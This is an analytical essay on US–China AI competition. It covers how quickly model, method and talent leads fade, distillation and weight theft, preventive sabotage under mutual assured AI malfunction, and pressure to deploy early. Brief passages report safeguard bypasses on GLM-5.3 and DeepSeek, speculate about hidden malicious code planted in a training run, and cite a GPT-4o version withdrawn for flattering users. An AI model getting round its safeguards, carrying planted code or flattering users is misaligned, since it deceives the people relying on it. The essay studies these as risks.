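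Outsiders know very little about how long developers keep finished models before releasing them. Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026, about two weeks before the public got it, but that does not show when Google finished training it. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate of their lead may be too low. The estimate could also be too high, since Chinese developers may have unreleased models of their own.

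If companies tell their governments about their unreleased models, each government will know more about its own country's models than about its rival's. This could make both governments think they are further ahead than they are, or make a nervous one imagine a secret model that does not exist. Fear of a hidden lead is harder to dispel than fear of a visible one, because a developer cannot prove that it has no better model in its data centres.

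### What developers held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at Anthropic, calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model, and the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

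Other American companies caught up quickly. By 23 June, OpenAI had a hacking model that beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

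Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 may not have caught up completely, because it scores 160 on the same index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. The defenders' head start over people using open models was therefore about five months, or a little more.

Five months is a useful but not generous time. With a median patching time of 107 days and a steady rate of patching, more than a third of systems would still be exposed after five months even if every patch had been ready on the first day, and many would have come later.

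The Anthropic team also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, asking a few more times was enough to get it to comply. Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

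Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access and argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too (Baptista and Chen). Uren (2026) thinks progress in open models has made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. He is probably right that restrictions cannot keep such abilities from determined attackers for long, but the patching times suggest a delay of a few months still protects many systems.

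OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will delay or withhold it, by choice or by law, if they see warning signs. Public scores become a less reliable guide to what developers' best models can do as developers hold more models back.

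Mythos shows that a perishable advantage can create urgency without leading to an attack. Anthropic expected its lead to be short and used it to help people fix their software. A government with the same five-month lead could have kept the flaws secret and built a stockpile of exploits.

### How exclusivity ends

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's exclusivity immediately. Offering the model as a paid service ends it only partly, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut customers off or limit how they modify the model.

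**Theft.** A thief who copies a model's weights takes away only the owner's monopoly. The owner still has the same model, unlike the owner of a stolen tank.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that espionage makes a large lead unlikely. They use a five-level scale of computer security, where a developer at the top level can withstand even a powerful state's highest-priority operations. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would very likely take more than a few months, so for now a capable state could steal the leading model's weights whenever it fell too far behind. They do not consider this argument conclusive, partly because developers might use AI to improve their security.

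Security breaches at AI companies in autumn 2026 led to no known loss of weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since spies who copied a model would try to leave no trace.

Stealing a model also gives a rival only a limited advantage. If the rival could match a new model on its own in about six months, theft saves it about six months at most. To keep up after that, it must know how to improve the model or steal the next one. It also needs chips. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage of compute might keep it from being competitive even if it had the same models as the United States.

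**Imitation.** In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need to break in, but it does need to be able to query the model. Keeping a model private therefore prevents distillation unless someone breaks in, and limiting access to registered customers makes it harder.

The White House complained about distillation in April 2026, and in September American security agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of it. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports researchers' suggestion that GLM-5.2 came partly from distilling American models. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond.

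It is unclear how much distillation helps. According to the White House memorandum, distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The larger gap on private benchmarks gives the White House's claim some support, but tuning models to public tests would produce the same pattern without distillation.

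**Independent discovery.** Several companies are trying to build the same kinds of model from similar ideas, so one will often reach a result soon after another. OpenAI's progress in hacking is an example, and there is no reason to suspect theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the argument that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up than to pull further ahead.

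### How long can a method stay secret?

Developers can publish a model without explaining how they made it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data. A rival that downloads the weights can study the model's design but may still not know how to train a better one.

A method can spread through a paper, a stolen file or the memory of someone who changes jobs. The central idea may fit in a short note, as with atomic theory in the 1940s. Sometimes even knowing that a rival has succeeded helps other researchers, because it shows that the problem is worth working on.

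How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people know it. If each person who knows it independently has a 1% chance a year of taking it to a foreign rival, the probability that a secret known to n people survives the year is 0.99ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance the secret survives a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 3.4 years |
| 200 | 13% | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 25 days |

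The 1% figure is invented, and some of those who leave would keep quiet. But the calculation shows why a company that wants to keep a method secret must tell few of its own staff. This hinders the company's research, because researchers cannot build on work they have not heard about.

A secret method that halves the compute needed for a given result also gives its owner only a short lead, less than five months at the current pace of progress in algorithms. A rival may find a different way to save as much compute. A method matters more if it makes possible something that rivals can't achieve with any amount of compute, but a rival that sees the resulting model will know that such a method exists.

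### Talent fades slowly

Good researchers are a more durable advantage than the methods they know today, because they can find new ones. If 10% of a country's leading researchers moved abroad each year and nobody replaced them, the country would still have half of them after about six and a half years. In practice, universities and companies train new researchers, and others arrive from abroad.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers still move between leading developers and between countries. They take this as a sign that governments are not yet in a race to AGI, since governments that believed they were racing would presumably try to stop this movement. A government that restricts its researchers' travel may keep more knowledge at home, but its researchers will learn less from foreign colleagues. Refusing visas protects some secrets, but the leader loses people it could have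 hired, who may then work for a rival.

Unlike a move abroad, a researcher's move from one American company to another reduces the first company's advantage without reducing the country's. It may even strengthen the national lead by spreading good methods among American companies.

Force is a poor way to acquire talent. An invading army can occupy a laboratory, but it can't make the staff have good ideas, and many of them would leave before it arrived. Killing researchers can destroy practical know-how, as David Albright thinks Israel did in Iran, but the attacker doesn't gain that know-how. It would also have to kill many people to set back a field in which several large companies understand most of the same methods.

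If AI systems take over most AI research, human talent will matter less. A company could run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, so its advantage would depend on the model's weights and the chips to run it. That advantage would be less durable than a team of people, whom rivals cannot copy, because a thief could take the weights and quickly end it.

### Applying the five tests

| Test | Unreleased weights | Secret methods | Research talent |
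|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does it fade? | Within months, or overnight after a theft | From weeks to years, depending on who knows | Over years |
| Does it give power over a rival? | Possibly a lot, given enough chips | Only through better models | Only through better methods and models |
| Does using it lock in a gain? | Theft and repairs can, but most uses do not | No | No |
| Can rivals see it? | Hardly | No | Mostly |
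| Can its holder renew it? | Yes, by training the next model | Yes, with enough researchers and compute | Yes, but slowly |

A lead in research talent creates very little pressure to act early. It changes slowly, both sides can see much of it in publications and job moves, and a government that is losing researchers can pay them more. A lead in methods fades faster, but a government cannot threaten anyone with a training technique, and using the technique early does not make the lead last longer.

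Unreleased models are the most troublesome of the three. One that excels at hacking could give a government a few months in which its rival has nothing comparable. The government would then have a reason to steal quietly and soon, like the holder of a short-lived exploit, but not to start a war.

Losing one model's edge is unlikely to justify preventive war, because the state's next model will normally restore most of it. If the overall lead in hacking had a half-life of two years, it would have to meet the same seven-point threshold as the lead in compute, but no benchmark shows whether it does.

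If the leader stops developing new models while its rival continues, it may be unable to renew its lead, and a three-month gap would be gone after roughly three months. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an American lead to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter than that, so the group thinks a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

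### Could a small lead grow?

The lead has been a few months for years, but it might grow once AI does most AI research. The company with the better model would then also do better research, and Delaney notes that a small initial lead could expand rapidly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer, though fast progress at several companies does not by itself widen the gap between them.

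A simple model shows how a lead could grow even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Let A be the leader's progress, measured in years of progress at today's pace, and suppose that each such year doubles the speed of research. Then

dA/dt = 2^A,

and if A starts at zero,

A = −log₂(1 − t ln 2),

where t is the time in years. The follower takes exactly the same path three months later.

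| Time since the start | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | −3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 7.4 months | 3.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 12 months | 20.5 months | 12.7 months | 7.8 months |
| 15 months | 34.9 months | 20.5 months | 14.4 months |

The last three columns are in months of progress at today's pace. The follower always reaches the leader's level three calendar months later, but the leader makes much more progress in those three months than it used to. The formula goes to infinity after about 17 months, so something must slow the process down before then. The doubling rate is invented, and if research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, the gap will not grow like this.

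The follower's shortage of chips could also widen the gap in calendar time, because with fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments it would take longer to repeat each of the leader's steps.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons for doubt. A slightly better model may not let the leader dominate its rivals, so it might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its weights or sabotage its work before it gained that lead. An intelligence explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. That risk gives the leader a reason for caution, but it would do little to reassure a follower, which a rival's runaway AI could also harm.

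Delaney adds that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice, and that China might expect to keep up by following quickly or stealing weights. Both methods get harder as progress speeds up. If research moved ten times as fast as today, a stolen model would fall behind by a year of progress at today's pace in about five weeks, unless the thief had enough chips to keep improving it.

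A leader whose advantage is growing has no reason to strike early, so the pressure to do so would shift to the follower. Better security at American companies would increase that pressure by preventing theft, the follower's easiest way to catch up. If the follower also couldn't match the leader's models on its own, it would be left with sabotage, threats or an agreement.

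## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A state that is behind in AI and can neither copy nor match the leading state's models might use force to slow that state down. The leading state might also attack, to stop others from catching up. Neither kind of attack is publicly known to have happened, so judging the danger requires comparing AI with earlier shifts in power and guessing what political leaders believe about AI.

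### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 430* from a later version of the paper: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival, so a state may have a motive to attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

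The winner of the race may be more dangerous than the loser, even though the loser has more to fear. In the simple model of preventive war, strong states were more likely to fight than weak ones, and a state that already had AGI would presumably be strong. It would also know what AGI could do, while a government that attacked to prevent AGI would be risking war on the basis of a forecast.

However, the monopoly might be too short to act on. If a rival were three to six months behind, as the best open-weight models are now, it could have its own AGI before the leader was ready to attack. The February 2026 attack on Iran took months of planning, and in some cases years. A leader would therefore need to prepare its attack in advance, unless an intelligence explosion had stretched its lead.

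Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives more weight to the trailing state's motives. He thinks a preventive attack might be especially likely if a competitor seemed about to win the race, and that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about monopolies. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Clark points out that teaching politicians how powerful AI might become could therefore make them more likely to attack.

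### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

Most ways of attacking an AI programme fall well short of war. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, models, and people from researchers to investors. An attacker could use anything from missiles to bribery.

A simple calculation shows why the price of an attack matters so much. Let q be the probability that the rival will come to dominate the attacker if nobody stops it, L the harm this would do, s the chance that the attack prevents it, and C the cost of the attack, including the risk of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when qsL is greater than C, which means when

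q > C / (sL).

The table uses invented numbers, with L set at 100.

| Type of attack | Cost, C | Chance of success, s | How sure the attacker must be, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strikes in peacetime | 50 | 40% | Never worthwhile |
| Missile strikes in a war that has already begun | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 5% | 20% |

With these numbers, missile strikes in peacetime are never worthwhile, because even a government certain of being dominated would lose 50 for an expected gain of 40. Covert sabotage is far less likely to work, but the government can justify it on much weaker evidence that it will be dominated. Mueller makes the same point without algebra, arguing that if an attack barely harms the attacker, even a tiny chance of success makes it tempting.

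He adds that nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces probably deter large attacks on either country. Some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side knows exactly which ones. Attacks that are easy to deny may also do less damage, which limits their appeal.

So Burdette and Demelash could be right that war is unlikely even if sabotage is fairly likely. The danger would then be that the victim discovers the sabotage and responds more forcefully than the attacker expected.

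### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

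They argue that a rival that builds superintelligence alone can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. They conclude that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*) and will disable threatening projects before it is too late. A government that expects its project to be disabled has little reason to try for a monopoly.

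Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will behave this way. They also recommend it, because they think it would let the United States and China improve their AI slowly and safely together. Delaney treats these as separate claims. Someone could accept the prediction and still hope it turns out to be wrong.

The threat depends on a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. Delaney's version, based partly on the original paper, has these steps:

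1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as secretly hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Strikes on AI infrastructure with tactical nuclear weapons.
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the country.

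He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the original proposal presents physical attacks as a last resort.

For MAIM to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it without starting a larger war. Delaney suggests that a country that wanted this stability could put its data centres in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It could also stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could watch its projects and sabotage them electronically instead of with missiles. Both sides would need a reliable way to check compliance, because otherwise each would be tempted to break out of the arrangement before the other did.

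If a laboratory's security is weak enough for Chinese spies to sabotage it, they can also steal from it, and perhaps criminals can too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so their strategy requires laboratories that rival states can sabotage but terrorists and criminals cannot break into.

Companies may not cooperate either. Mueller points out that private firms own most of the American AI industry and that much of it is duplicated, so it would be physically and politically difficult to make it vulnerable on purpose.

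Better security could make things worse in another way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Of the options in the table above, a government would lose sabotage and keep missile attacks, which it would use rarely but with much worse results.

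### How likely is it?

Delaney puts numbers on the prediction, taking China as the potential attacker. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives

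0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

The same numbers imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause a six-month delay, and a 17% chance that China carries them out and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney's estimates sound much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, but they cover cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as acts of war. They are also personal guesses, and modest changes to them would make a large difference. If each step had a 50% chance, the chance that MAIM works as predicted would fall to about 13%.

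Delaney thinks that whether anyone should want it to work depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a pause might accept some strikes to get one, but someone whose main worry is nuclear winter would not.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

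*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is the best-known critique of MAIM. Mazarr, who later restated it, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and that neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Delaney reports the opposite view, that computing power is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since crippling a whole industry takes many more attacks than interrupting one training run.

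A state may also not know when to attack. A government can tell when nuclear missiles have been launched, but AI improves gradually. If a country's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, it grows by about 10% a month, and no single month stands out as the time to attack. Delaney notes that the leader could exploit this by expanding slowly enough never to provoke an attack.

Defenders of MAIM reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO never shot. An attacker could also start with a few cyberattacks, which would show the leading state that it was close to provoking a more serious attack and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

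Sabotage works best as a warning if the victim understands that it is one. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers instead. To make the warning clear, the attacker has to give up some of the secrecy that made sabotage less risky, and a victim that correctly identifies the attacker may retaliate.

Mazarr's next objection is that intelligence about a rival's AI would be too unreliable to justify a war. Brundage, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but doubts that visible signs alone would reveal whether its use is civilian or military. Delaney is more optimistic about espionage, because American companies' security probably won't keep China from following their technical progress. But he concedes that predicting a new technology's effects is much harder than tracking its development. Even a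 spy who knew all of a model's test scores might not know whether it threatened China's survival.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on preventive attacks, observes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. In the formula above, uncertainty about whether AI will bring dominance lowers q for a leader who would otherwise be convinced that it will, and raises q for one who would otherwise dismiss the idea.

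A final objection is that MAIM rewards speed. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike, so the threat of attack gives states a reason to hurry and hide their work. Delaney, however, expects an intelligence explosion to be slow enough for the other side to notice.

Mazarr himself expects progress to be even slower than that. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will take years to become useful products or weapons. If he is right, no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. That would remove much of the reason for his worry about racing, but also much of the reason for MAIM.

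He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. In the Cold War, mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM keeps both sides permanently ready to strike first, on evidence that they might misread. This warning seems right for missiles but is less clear for cyberattacks, which governments already carry out against one another all the time without starting wars.

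David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts part of the idea and has looked for changes that would let MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Delaney titled their blunter critique "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since replied to the critics.

### Why not just catch up?

China may have little interest in attacking. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to be a fast follower, letting the Americans reach AGI first and then making better use of it. China would then prioritise espionage, and an attack would damage the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company.

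The strategy depends on the gap staying small. If China can match American models within months, it has no need to sabotage them. But China might have to reconsider if its shortage of chips or a sudden acceleration in AI research left it too far behind to follow.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach the most important milestones without a substantial gap between them. They add that even a state with a temporary lead would be very unsure how large the lead was and how long it would last, so it would have less reason to attempt anything dramatic.

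Chinese leaders do not appear to hold the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Most reports Mazarr has seen suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best models. Delaney adds that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This could leave China unprepared, but it also makes an attack less likely for now.

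*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a more mixed picture. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the main goal of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley. He also argues that having AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to find tasks valuable enough to justify the cost of using it.

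Stokes nevertheless wants the United States to prepare for a China that gets ahead. He recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. He also wants them to prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. Press coverage concentrated on the most extreme intervention, bombing Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. Stokes discusses this, but says officials would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and consider the risk of a general war.

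The arms analyst William Hartung, who works for the non-profit Project on Government Oversight in Washington, has warned about the dangers of striking Chinese data centres. An exercise simulating such a strike might well persuade American officials that he is right, since they would have to name the targets and deal with China's simulated response. But Chinese officials may find it hard to tell the exercise from a real plan to attack.

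Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. An attacker would struggle to justify the war at home or abroad. They observe that governments may be too complacent about the risk of losing control of AI, and that this complacency also makes preventive war less likely. If so, a frightening demonstration of what AI can do could lead to better safety rules but also raise the risk of attack.

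### What could an attack destroy?

Based on figures from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI, the United States has about 29 million H100-equivalents and China has about 4 million. An attacker would have to destroy about 86% of American computing power to reduce it to China's present level.

The table gives estimates of how long recovery would take. They assume that the United States keeps receiving 72% of Nvidia's current output, that China has only Huawei's, and that both have buildings and electricity for the new chips. The last column shows how long better algorithms would take to make up for the loss if nobody replaced any chips and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year.

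| Share of chips destroyed | Time for the US to replace them | Time for China to replace them | Time for better algorithms to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 months | 27 months | 5 months |
| 86% | 18 months | 47 months | 13 months |
| 99% | 21 months | 54 months | 31 months |

These figures are rough. Research would slow after an attack because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the last column is probably too optimistic. Rebuilding power supplies could take longer than replacing chips. China might recover faster than the table suggests by importing or smuggling chips, and the United States might recover more slowly if it lost access to Taiwan's factories.

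Still, China would need more than twice as long as the United States to replace the same share of its chips, so an American attack would delay China longer than a Chinese attack would delay the United States. This gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's view that a leader defending its monopoly is more likely to attack than a follower trying to prevent one.

It also casts doubt on Mueller's suggestion that a state losing the race might accept an exchange of attacks in which its opponent lost something more valuable than it did. If China and the United States each lost half their chips, China would take longer to replace them. The exchange would make sense for China only if it could do much more damage than it suffered, or if it depended much less on having the best models.

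Even an attack that destroyed 99% of a country's chips might not stop it from training advanced models. The United States would have about 290,000 H100-equivalents left, about nine times as many as it would need to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. China would have about 40,000 H100-equivalents left, just enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in the same time. But the surviving chips would be scattered among many sites, and the army, banks and hospitals would want them too.

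A model can easily survive the destruction of the data centre that trained it, because its developer can store copies of the weights in several places. Brundage cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese AI companies have flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls, and anyone who can move data that way can also keep a copy of a model out of an attacker's reach. After an attack, researchers would still know how to train the next model. Developers also save their progress during training, so cutting the power to a data centre would not usually force them to start again.

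Covert sabotage could avoid some of these problems by making the model unreliable. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or claim that it had. Either could make it hard for the United States to trust the model with military work. A false claim would take China almost no effort, but American engineers might spend months looking for code that was not there. The trick would work less well each time and would be no use against a developer that could show its systems were clean.

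Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly failed to produce strategic effects, which is a reason for caution about what hackers can achieve. He thinks AI will change this mainly by relieving the shortage of human experts, which has been the greatest limit so far. The same AI could also help defenders check their training runs, and the companies most likely to be attacked also have the best models.

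A six-month delay could matter more in AI than it did for nuclear programmes. Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran each seem to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about that long, which is little compared with the years a country may need to build a bomb. But a follower only three to six months behind in AI could use a six-month delay to catch up with the leader, provided the leader did not delay it too. To stay level, the follower would then have to progress as fast as the leader or attack again, and the leader would be better prepared for a second attack.

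*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly because an attacker has less to gain if it expects the industry to recover quickly.

Only the most extreme step on Delaney's ladder offers a much longer delay. He reports that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States might set AI development back by years. They would also wreck much of the power grid, and the American government would be very unlikely to treat them as a limited attack on its data centres.

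### Data centres as targets in other wars

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This showed that data centres are vulnerable to an enemy with ordinary weapons, at least within range. The bombing isn't evidence either way about preventive attacks on AI, because Iran was already fighting the United States for other reasons, and bombing data centres in the Gulf could do little to slow American AI research.

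Countries can run data centres on foreign soil, as Brundage notes, so destroying a rival's computing power may mean attacking a third country. Such an attack could bring new enemies into the war and would leave everything on the rival's own territory untouched, though it might seem safer than bombing that territory.

Mueller expects that China and the United States might attack each other's AI industries in a war over Taiwan, either to pressure the other government or to weaken its army and economy. Delaney agrees that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. The risk of starting a war is much of what deters an attack, and that risk disappears once a war has begun. In the example with invented numbers, a government that would never have fired missiles in peacetime would do so in wartime if it saw at least an even chance of being dominated later.

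A preventive motive could therefore make a war worse without having caused it. A government that had worried for years about its rival's AI programme might use the war to destroy as much of the programme as possible, as the United States did with Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991. The rival might see attacks on data centres far from the battlefield as a sign that its attacker intended much more than to win the fight over Taiwan.

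## Does a fading lead push developers to deploy too early?

A developer that is losing its lead can respond without attacking anyone, by training its next model sooner, testing it less, or releasing it before a rival has something similar. Unlike a missile strike, cutting a month of testing doesn't need a government's approval or invite retaliation. A company can do it on its own authority and may never learn what the testing would have revealed.

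Launching early also brings in money, so it is probably a more common response to a fading lead than attacking a rival. No attack on a rival's AI programme is publicly known, whereas Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives several signs of haste. In 2025, AI companies typically reported a few days to a few weeks of outside testing. Two years earlier, they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage doubts that better testing explains all of the change, because faulty models kept reaching the public. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

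These examples suggest that competition causes haste, but not that a shrinking lead makes it worse. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers an early argument that it does. The paper models several teams that can each improve their chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. More teams and more hostility between them also increase the danger.

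### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a global disaster would not slow players down, because one that holds back suffers the same disaster if its rival goes ahead.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Whoever deploys it becomes the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise each player loses D. The leader can therefore expect

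L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Subtracting one from the other gives

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

D has disappeared. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0, and V = 20, I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 100. The leader's expected payoff is −41 and the follower's is −50. Both would be better off if nobody ever deployed, which would give each of them 0, but each would rather lead than follow.

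With these costs and risks, leading beats following once V is above 2, but the leader can expect to gain from deployment only if V is above 102. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D were 1,000, the top of the range would rise to 1,002 and the bottom would stay at 2. A worse catastrophe would only widen the range in which the players race toward a result that neither should want. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would slow the race by itself.

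He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its rival is deterred too. The destructiveness of war is therefore a reason not to strike. Deciding against deploying AGI, however, still leaves a state exposed to its rival's mistakes.

If the follower's share, S, were 0.4 in this model, V would have to exceed 10 before leading was better, and with an even split nobody would have a reason to go first. Tan expects S to be close to zero. But if rivals can match a new model within months, as they can now, S may be much larger. A lead that fades quickly could then make winning less valuable, even though it gives the leader less time.

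### What if waiting makes AI safer?

The catastrophe cancels out only if its probability is the same regardless of who deploys and when. In Tan's analysis, a player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D(π_self − π_rival). If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, and D is 100, this "saviour premium" is 10. A larger D therefore encourages haste. Both players may believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

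The assumption about timing is harder to defend. Tan assumes that safety improves with research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is research time and λ is the speed of learning. But he compares leading and following at a single moment, as if whenever one player held back, the other would deploy immediately. The rival might wait too, which would reduce the risk for both.

Suppose that π is 0.5 today and will be 0.75 in a year, which fits Tan's equation if the players have already done one year of research. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to deploy today or wait a year. If they choose the same, each has an even chance of being first. With the other numbers unchanged and no discounting, a player can expect the following:

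| | Rival deploys today | Rival waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy today | −45.5 | −41 |
| Wait a year | −50 | −18 |

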